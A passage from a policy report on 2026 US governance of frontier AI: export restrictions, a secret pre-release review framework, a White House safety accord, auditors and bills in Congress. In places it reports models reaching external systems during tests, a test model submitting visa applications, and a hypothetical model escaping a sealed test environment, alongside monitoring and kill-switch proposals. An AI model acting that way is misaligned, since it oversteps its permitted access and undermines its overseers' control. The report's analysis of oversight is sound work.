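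| Procurement | Refusing to buy a company's models, or setting conditions for buying them | Does not directly restrict sales to the public |
| Supply-chain designation | Keeping a supplier out of military work | Needs a security reason; does not stop a public release |

None of these is a general power to approve models. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit scheme that lacked even a plausible basis in statute.

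Free speech protections limit all of these powers, so officials may not use a contract, a sanction or an export rule to punish a company for its opinions. A model's answers may also have some protection, because they are text that people want to read, but the law on this is unsettled.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had already challenged one of these powers in court. The company and the Pentagon had disagreed about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and specifically about contract terms that would have let the military use AI models "for any lawful purpose". In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and by early March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. The military had to stop using the models, and defence contractors could not use them in government work.

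The Pentagon made two designations under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026).

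The appeals ruling gives the government more power than the facts of the dispute suggest. Almost every developer that hosts and updates its own models can influence them, so the same reasoning could apply to any company that disputes contract terms with the Pentagon. But a designation is a poor substitute for licensing because it doesn't prevent a company from releasing a model. Anthropic was still under a designation when it released Fable 5 to the public.

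The dispute also made people suspicious of the export order. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The request to OpenAI two weeks later makes it less likely that the order was purely a grudge, since OpenAI was on much better terms with the White House. Still, OpenAI received a request before its launch rather than a legal order after it, as Anthropic had.

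### The argument that this is licensing

Critics on the right and left reached the same conclusion. On 26 June the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, published *What Should Be Done* (2026), which argued that the June executive order had in effect created compulsory approval. It also said that nobody knew what a developer had to do to pass, and that even the administration did not seem to know.

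The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects to secret, unchecked power. With such power, a president could give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election, or demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release.

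Reddy (2026), in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, explains how a voluntary scheme can become compulsory without a change in the law. The list of early partners makes participation commercially valuable, and the classified test pushes developers to approach the government. Reddy also considers whether developers could make the scheme irrelevant by staying away, but thinks this unlikely after what happened to Anthropic.

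The administration answers that the order expressly disclaims licensing, that companies choose whether to take part, and that the risks were urgent. The urgency argument is serious because a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software could do a lot of damage in the months an agency needs to write a rule, and Congress had not passed a law for such cases. But some officials undercut the claim that participation was voluntary. When Lutnick lifted the restriction, he wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026)).

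A licensing system and a voluntary one with an emergency power can look alike from outside, since officials stop a release in both. They differ in what a developer may do when nobody has found anything wrong:

| Question | Licensing | Voluntary review with an emergency power | Anthropic, 12 June | OpenAI, 26 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer refuse? | No | Yes, unless officials find a specific danger | No | Yes, in law |
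| What leads to the restriction? | The model is of a regulated kind | A danger found in that model | A reported jailbreak | "Mythos-like" ability |
| When does it begin? | Before release | When officials find the danger | Three days after release | Before general release |
| Are the criteria public? | They should be | They should be | No | No |

The Anthropic order was legally binding, but it resembled an emergency measure because it responded to a reported flaw in one model. The request to OpenAI was not binding, but it resembled licensing because it came before general release and was based on how capable the model was. The critics' argument assumes that OpenAI agreed to wait because it had seen, in Anthropic's case, what could happen to a company that did not. That probably influenced OpenAI, though it was already cooperating before 12 June and had supported the executive order.

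Mayer Brown suggests BIS could publish a temporary export classification with technical limits, so that every developer would know which models concern the government. Rozenshtein and the Center for American Progress want Congress to define any power to restrict a model. Anthropic says the process should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

If a developer declined a request like the one to OpenAI and released its model anyway, the government's response would show whether the scheme is voluntary or licensing. It would be voluntary if officials stepped in only after finding a specific danger and withdrew once the developer had fixed it, but licensing if they sent an export letter because the developer had not waited. When Representative Ami Bera asked in July what would make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools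 at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process.

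## The unpublished framework and the White House accord, August to December 2026

In June 2026 officials restricted two releases before they had a written procedure for reviewing models. The June executive order gave them until 1 August to write one. They finished the framework on time but decided not to publish it. Eight weeks later, the leaders of six companies signed a White House accord, promising to check their own safety controls and to hire outsiders to check them too. The voluntary framework covers what the government may examine before a release, and the accord, also voluntary, covers how companies supervise themselves.

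### Who saw the framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day the Office of the National Cyber Director went through it with companies in private. More than ten attended, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, according to 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. A source told Nolan (2026) that only a handful of companies attended (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Officials held more than one meeting that day, so both accounts could be right.

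Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft before the deadline, so they had more say than the others. But they may not have known what officials did with their comments. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported just before the meeting that these three companies and Meta had yet to see the details. The text may not have been quite final. Nolan writes that the companies present agreed to the arrangement, but 高 cites reports that they were still discussing whether to meet again to settle details.

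Officials generally left out smaller and open-source developers, according to Semafor reporting cited in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Press accounts of the meetings mention no academics, consumer groups or independent testers. By contrast, even participants with little direct access to the people writing the EU's code of practice could read each draft and object to it.

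### What is known of its contents

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News, and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). No leaked copy appears to have surfaced since, although a news site had printed the whole May draft of the executive order. What outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed people who heard about the August meetings, and most of it was reported in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

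| Subject | What these people reported | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks | What "state-of-the-art" and "national security risk" mean |
| Open-weight models | Excluded; nothing in the framework restricts them after release | Whether a developer may submit one anyway |
| Timing | Up to 30 days, with versions as close to release as possible | Whether officials can ask for more time |
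| Reviewers | Various officials instead of a single office | Who leads, and who settles disagreements |
| Security | High-security storage and detailed logs of who uses the model | Whose employees face limits on access |
| Trusted partners | Nothing | How officials and developers choose them |
| A dangerous result | Nothing | What officials may ask the developer to do |

The reported definition of a covered model does not quite match the one in the order, which relies on a classified threshold of cyber skill. A framework for "national security risks" might also cover models that could help someone make a biological weapon, or the classified threshold may supply the missing definition. Either way, a developer may have to ask the government whether its model is covered.

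Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days, which could mean the developer's employees or the government's. Nolan takes it to mean the developer's, which would be a major change because companies often use unreleased models internally for months. The rule more likely concerns government employees, because few companies would volunteer for a scheme that stopped them from using their own model for a month. The framework was also supposed to cover confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property while the government has access, and a log of users would help reassure a company that officials will not leak its model.

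The request for nearly finished versions addresses the executives' earlier complaint that officials might test a model still in training. But if testers find a serious problem, the developer will have little time to retrain the model before its planned launch.

### Why leave out open-weight models?

The exclusion of open-weight models is one of the better-supported details. 高 attributes it to two people who attended, and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported it in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exclusion is odd, because a review before release is most valuable for a model that the developer cannot withdraw afterwards.

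Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. He is right that a scheme based on cooperation with Washington will not attract Chinese developers. Officials had considered other measures against them, including trade restrictions and an advisory against using their models. But that is no reason to let American developers publish powerful weights without the same review. The gap matters less while open-weight models trail the best closed ones, because a model behind the state of the art would fall outside the definition anyway.

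Competition may be part of the explanation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, campaigns for open models, and the company sent staff to the August meetings. Huang had met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The timing suggests that Huang may have influenced the text, but nobody has shown that he did.

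### The dispute over secrecy

The White House has given little public justification for keeping the framework secret. An official told Axios only that the government does not have to "broadcast" a text just because it is unclassified.

Officials have good reason to keep part of the scheme secret. If they published the cyber tests and the score that counts as dangerous, a developer could train a model to score just below it. Foreign intelligence services would learn which attacks worried American agencies most. Hackers could also use published results to identify the models most worth stealing or jailbreaking.

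These are much stronger reasons to hide the tests and the threshold, which the order already classifies, than to hide the procedure. It would not help anyone break into a computer if officials published how a developer asks for a decision, which agencies take part, how they protect the model and what happens after a bad result.

Five Democratic senators, Chris Coons, Kirsten Gillibrand, Mark Kelly, Adam Schiff and Mark Warner, wrote to senior officials on 3 August, MeriTalk reported. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) asks for an unclassified account, within 30 days, of how the administration decides that a model is dangerous enough to restrict. Officials could put any secrets in a classified annex. The framework was still unpublished when the 30 days ran out in early September.

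The senators also argued that unpredictable restrictions push customers towards Chinese models. According to CyberScoop, they noted that one Chinese developer's share price had nearly doubled while Anthropic was under export controls. That is weak evidence, since many things could have moved the price. But the general point is sound, because a business that might lose its American model overnight has a reason to keep another one ready.

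On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group, which ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They accepted in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that officials might need to withhold some portions, but wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, partly because Congress was considering laws on the same subject. The request for "standards" may go too far if it includes the threshold, but the rest seems reasonable.

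The organisations also warned that secrecy could lead to regulatory capture, in which rules serve the industry rather than the public. Companies that attended the briefing can plan their launches around the 30 days and prepare the paperwork, while those that did not must decide whether to join a scheme whose terms they have never read. Nolan reports that small developers also worry customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

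However, companies outside the scheme also avoid its delays, and most developers of less advanced systems will probably be outside it. The disadvantage is greatest for an uninvited company that is close to the frontier. Publishing the procedure would remove much of that disadvantage with little harm to security.

Publication alone would not ensure that the secret tests are sound. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluation standards, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. Checking the tests would take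 time, but the centres could do it before a particular model arrived.

### Models reviewed and foreign access

No developer appears to have published an account of taking a named model through the framework. The best-documented American review of 2026, of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, ended before officials had finished writing the framework. A developer might be silent because its model was not covered, it declined to take part, or the results are classified, and outsiders cannot tell which. Semafor expected the new process to mirror evaluations already under way, so the change in August may have been small for companies whose models CAISI was already testing.

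OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company rated "Critical" for cyber danger, would be an obvious candidate. British testers have said when they had the model, but the dates of any American review under the framework do not appear to be public. A developer could disclose how many days officials had with the model, which agencies took part and whether it changed the model because of the review, without revealing the classified tests.

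It is also unclear whether a developer may share a model with an allied government during the American review. In August, Axios could not establish whether foreign governments could be trusted partners, a status that would normally make them wait until the American window closed. The EU declined to comment, and Britain did not respond. In October, Conner of the Center for American Progress was still asking whether the framework rules out such sharing.

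UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its public release, which suggests that there is no complete ban. This evidence is not conclusive, because OpenAI might have completed an American review first, obtained permission or kept the model outside the framework.

### The accord of 29 September

Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, and a separate order that day directed federal agencies to use it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. The White House later listed Musk's company as SpaceX. Meta had previously refused to sign the EU's code. Microsoft did not sign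 the accord, although it has a testing agreement with CAISI.

Unlike the framework, the two-page accord is public. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of checks:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It should also ensure that models do not hack into other systems in unintended ways.
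2. **An internal safety team.** This team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensure that the company acts on them.

If a model escapes from a sealed test environment, the company's monitoring should raise an alarm. If it does not, the safety team should discover the fault when it tests the monitoring. If that team misses the fault, or managers ignore its warning, the auditor should find the problem and tell the directors. The system works only if people at each stage are willing to report bad news about their colleagues or clients.

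The promise about hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed over the summer that models had reached external systems during tests. The accord applies during training as well as after release, so it covers test incidents like these, which the EU may struggle to punish.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now, the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

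### The task force and its deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced the leaders of a new Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. His vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary; and Scott Kupor. Trump said the task force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). That is a much wider group than the companies that saw the August framework.

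The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that this started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. The members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Bloomberg reported.

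According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run a group on the accord, and Michael is setting up a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". The warning system could fill an important gap, because state laws do not require companies to report most incidents that injure nobody.

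The accord had no dates, so on 3 December officials met the six companies and agreed some. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines:

| What each company agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own model safety team | December 2026 |
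| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Announce a dated plan for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | January 2027 |
| Aim to have independent directors meet and check that it is keeping the accord | January 2027 |

Companies are due to hire auditors a month before they must have standards for the auditors to check. An early start could help an auditor learn how the company works, but an auditor that helps write the standards will later judge its own work. The board committees may also meet before any auditor has reported, because there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

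### How an audit differs from government review

| Question | Company audit under the accord | Government review under the June order |
|---|---|---|
| What does it examine? | Whether the company's controls work | How dangerous the model's cyber abilities are |
| Who chooses the examiner? | The company | The government |
| When does it happen? | No fixed time, and no link to a release | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
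| Who receives the result? | The board committee | Officials, who may share it with the developer |
| Can the examiner stop a release? | No | No |

An audit and a review can produce very different findings about the same company. Suppose a developer promises to record every attempt by its new model to reach the internet, and does so reliably. An auditor could correctly report that this control works, and government testers might still find that the model can break into a well-defended network. The auditor's report would be little help in judging whether the model was safe to release.

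Audits can also reveal things that a short review would miss, because an auditor can read months of records, interview staff and find out whether managers ignored warnings. A developer that undergoes both an audit and a government review is therefore better scrutinised than one that undergoes only one of them. But neither process gives an outsider the power to keep a dangerous model off the market.

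### Nobody accredits the auditors

Avani Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified to do an audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would profit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

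A company could hire the firm that designed its controls as its auditor, or ask an auditor to examine only a small part of its work. The limits on the outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face attack have already shown how much scope matters.

Desai recommends minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their business relationships, and independent checks on their work. She also wants audit reports to state what the auditor did not examine. These rules would make it harder for a company to present a narrow audit as proof that its models are safe, but they might also make audits too expensive for smaller developers. States may settle some of these questions first, since California is creating a register of AI auditors and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

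### What could make companies keep their promises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under federal consumer protection law. It could easily make a case against a company that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned. Proving deception would be harder if the company had hired a friendly auditor for a narrow job, because the accord does not define independence. The board meeting commitment is almost impossible to break, because companies promised only to "aim" to hold one.

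The FTC was already investigating AI companies before the accord. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). The inquiry had begun that summer, and the FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

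Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

Even a successful case might not lead to an immediate fine. The FTC usually responds to a first deceptive claim with an order, and can seek fines if the company breaks it. Past orders have required technology companies to undergo outside assessments for many years, so the FTC could turn a voluntary audit into a compulsory one. Ferguson leads both the FTC and part of the task force that oversees the accord, which makes this threat more credible. His dual role also gives companies a reason to suspect that the FTC will treat them better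 if they please the task force.

Customers could get firmer promises through contracts. A bank could require its AI supplier to have an annual audit by a qualified firm, and cancel the contract or claim damages if the supplier did not. Federal agencies could add similar terms when they buy AI services. Ordinary users lack the bargaining power to demand such terms. California law requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so a company that included its accord promises in its framework could be fined for breaking them.

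Companies may meet the first deadlines to avoid bad publicity, since journalists will ask in January whether each has hired an auditor. The risk of bad publicity will have less effect on audit quality, because none of the announced commitments requires a company to publish the results.

The strongest incentive may be fear of another order like the one against Anthropic in June. Jessica Ji of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology said the White House had in effect built a system of "soft compliance", in which a company cannot really refuse once officials consider its model a security risk. The Center for American Progress calls the export controls an implicit threat to every future frontier model.

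But this threat is poorly suited to enforcing the accord. Export law lets officials restrict foreign access to dangerous technology, which has little to do with whether a company hires its auditor on time. Companies may therefore put more effort into staying on good terms with officials than into improving their controls.

The new warning system could also be less useful if companies are afraid to report jailbreaks promptly. Anthropic lost 18 days of sales after officials learned of a single jailbreak. The government could reduce this fear by publishing in advance how it will respond to a report and what a company must do to keep its model available.

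## Bills in Congress that would give review legal force

The June executive order and the September accord both depend on companies' consent. By early December 2026, Congress had three detailed proposals to replace that consent with a legal duty. Representative Lori Trahan had revised her FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had drafted the SAFE AI Act. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

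None of the three bills is law. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will then have to introduce their bills again. Democrats take control that month, which should help, since Maloy is the only Republican sponsoring or cosponsoring any of the three. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that President Trump still opposed regulation in September. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

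### What each bill would do

| Subject | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a model must meet | No binding federal safety standard | The regulator's approval | Safety standards set by the government |
| Who can stop a release | The government, if the model is dangerous | The regulator, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary, if the danger is unacceptable |
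| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a joint bill by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The July text, U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. It puts the main duties on two groups of developers, according to their finances over the previous three years:

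| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same, plus an assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

A company is covered only if it meets both financial tests, so a laboratory that had raised and spent billions but sold nothing would be exempt from even the lighter duties.

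The audit would cover whether a developer followed its own framework, and the assessment would cover whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. This would close a gap in the Illinois law, under which a company that promises little has an easier audit. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verification organisations, which would have to prove their independence from the industry and submit their test methods. An organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless it had spotted the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. Verifiers would therefore have a reason to report bad news about a client, which they lack under the White House accord.

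The July bill sets the standard for "acceptable" risk by comparing costs and benefits. A model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would bring benefits *B*, and would with probability *p* cause a disaster costing *L*. On a simple expected-value reading, the risk is acceptable if

*p* < *B* / *L*

If a model's benefits were $20 billion and the possible loss were $100 billion, a verifier could accept any probability of that loss below 20 percent. The bill does not require this reading, and a verifier could give extra weight to deaths or to harm suffered by people who gain nothing from the model. But the definition gives wide discretion to whoever estimates the benefits.

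Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the three bills that would create a full licensing scheme. Private organisations would verify the models, and a developer could not release one without approval. Schiff introduced the bill on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies.

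The SAFE AI Act comes closer to that idea. Government staff would work inside the companies and test models both before developers used them internally and before they offered them to others. The draft would also let CAISI require developers to accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use these powers to effectively ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties, so Hugging Face could have sought compensation from OpenAI for the attack in July.

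*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that the bill would include civil penalties, with "due process" for companies. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the act became law. Most other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, they would start on 1 September 2028, and developers would probably have released several generations of models by then.

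The narrower AI Kill Switch Act deals only with emergencies. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. The bill would be a useful addition to any of the three larger ones, because an order to stop a model achieves little if its developer has never tested how to stop it. But if Congress passed it alongside the SAFE AI Act, two departments could give orders about the same model, and Congress would need to decide which one prevailed.

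### One model under three laws

Suppose an American company has earned $8 billion and spent $15 billion on AI over three years. It has used 5 × 10^26 operations to train a model that, in the company's own tests, breaks into a well-defended network most of the time. The company plans to have staff start using the model on 1 July and to launch it publicly on 1 October.

**Under the FRONTIER Act,** the company would be a very large developer on the July figures. It would test the model against the risk thresholds in its own framework and decide whether to use and release it. A licensed verifier would assess the company's safeguards, but the July definition does not tie that assessment to a launch date. If officials did nothing, the model would go on sale on 1 October. The Commerce Department could suspend its development or deployment under a power in the July bill, according to Policy Gradients'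 *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*.

Under the MONITOR Act, a private verifier would examine the model before 1 October, and the regulator would then decide whether it could be released. If the regulator did nothing, the model would stay off the market. This is the most important practical difference between the two bills, because an overworked agency will often do nothing.

The SAFE AI Act would give government evaluators access to the model before 1 July, three months earlier than a check tied to the public launch. They could assess its capabilities before thousands of employees connected it to the company's systems. The Commerce Secretary could block the launch if the model failed the federal standards or seemed unacceptably dangerous.

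In each case the company could first try to persuade officials by adding safeguards and asking for another test. If that failed, it could challenge the decision in court under the Administrative Procedure Act, unless Congress wrote a special appeal route into the law. Companies generally cannot use that act to challenge an export order like Anthropic's. The company could also ask a judge to suspend the decision at once, but it would have to show that it was likely to win and would suffer harm that money could not later repair. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess the government about national security. Challenging a delay is even harder, because a court can order an agency to make an overdue decision but rarely does so within the few months that matter for a new model.

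### How the proposals changed

Earlier bills proposing federal approval had made little progress. In the previous Congress, senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed barring the sale of advanced AI systems until they met safety criteria under a Department of Energy programme, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). A year later, they were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

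The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026. The table shows the main changes.

| Subject | June draft | July bill | Revised bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws on frontier developers | Overridden for three years | Federal rules take precedence on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure | Stronger state laws survive |
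| Regulator | CAISI, with a director chosen by the Commerce Secretary | A new under secretary; no mention of CAISI | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation | No route for reporting violations | n/a |
| A model deceiving its developer | Not a reportable incident | Reportable if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe | n/a |

The override of state laws drew the most criticism. The June draft could have displaced several state laws on AI developers, including three on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought the override would make it do more harm than good. Americans for Responsible Innovation made the same complaint about the July bill in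 *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, and also objected to its lack of a route for whistleblowers.

Industry critics attacked the June draft's audits as too aggressive, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, though the draft's penalty was only $1 million per violation. For a company with $5 billion in revenue over three years, the July bill's upper threshold, that would be 0.02 percent of the total. The July bill kept the audits, with support from Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification. Fathom's chief executive, quoted by Capitol Releases, wanted a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes.

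Trahan's revision gave critics of the override what they wanted, but it may have lost her Obernolte's support. He has not put his name to the new version, though she says they are still talking. Meanwhile, Senate negotiators' September draft combined a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The states would give up their own laws in exchange for a federal power that none of them has. That would be a reasonable exchange if the federal agency had the staff and the will to use the power. Otherwise it would be a poor one, because nobody else could act in the agency's place.

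### What the companies proposed

OpenAI supported licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. OpenAI's more cautious blueprint of June 2026 would require CAISI to test frontier models before release but would not let it block them. Private assessors would do other checks. Companies would remain liable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption for following the rules.

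The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found two weaknesses in OpenAI's proposal. The compulsory test would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every release. The proposal would also rely on a market of private assessors that does not yet exist, although government staff could probably examine the five or so frontier developers faster and more independently. The paper also treats liability as what would give the other duties consequences, but OpenAI stated it only as a principle. The SAFE AI draft goes further by using government evaluators and writing liability into the bill.

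Anthropic, by contrast, has moved towards supporting stricter regulation. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for compulsory disclosure of tests and risk-management plans, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The company now supports a federal power to block dangerous models. After the export order in June, a power with published criteria and a right of appeal might harm the company less than the present arrangement.

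Google proposed an industry-backed body under federal oversight. The nearest American model is probably the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that supervises stockbrokers. Brokers fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its rules. A similar body for AI could hire engineers at market salaries and update its tests without waiting for a federal rule. But a handful of AI developers would dominate any body they funded, whereas thousands of brokers share the cost and control of the Authority.

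Developers of open-weight models object to licensing, shutdown duties and liability. Because they cannot control downloaded copies, a strict rule could amount to a ban on publishing weights. The July FRONTIER Act took a middle course, treating the release of weights as an example of a change that calls for a new risk assessment. That seems right for a model whose hosted version relied on filters, since people who download the weights do not get the filters. Liability for every later misuse would be harder to justify, because the developer could prevent most of it only by keeping the model closed.

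### The argument over licensing

The best reason for a licence is that some harms are permanent. A court can make a company pay for damage, but it cannot bring back the dead or recall weights that thousands of people have copied. A company worth $20 billion also cannot pay for a $200 billion disaster, so its owners gain all the profit from a risky release but bear only part of the possible loss. Competition adds to the problem, because a developer that delays a launch for extra tests may lose customers to a rival that does not, even if both would prefer to be careful. A licence removes that disadvantage by requiring every developer to wait.

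The main cost is delay. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *H* the harm it would then do, *r* the share of that harm a review would prevent, and *C* the cost of waiting. Review is worth having if

*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*

If a month's delay costs developers and users $400 million, a disaster would cost $50 billion and a review would prevent half of that loss, review pays when the probability of a disaster, *p*, exceeds 1.6 percent. A minor upgrade probably falls below that threshold, and a model with a large jump in hacking ability may be well above it. Much of the disagreement about licensing is therefore about *p*, which nobody can measure directly. The calculation supports a quick screening for most models and a long review for a few, which is roughly how UK AISI already works.

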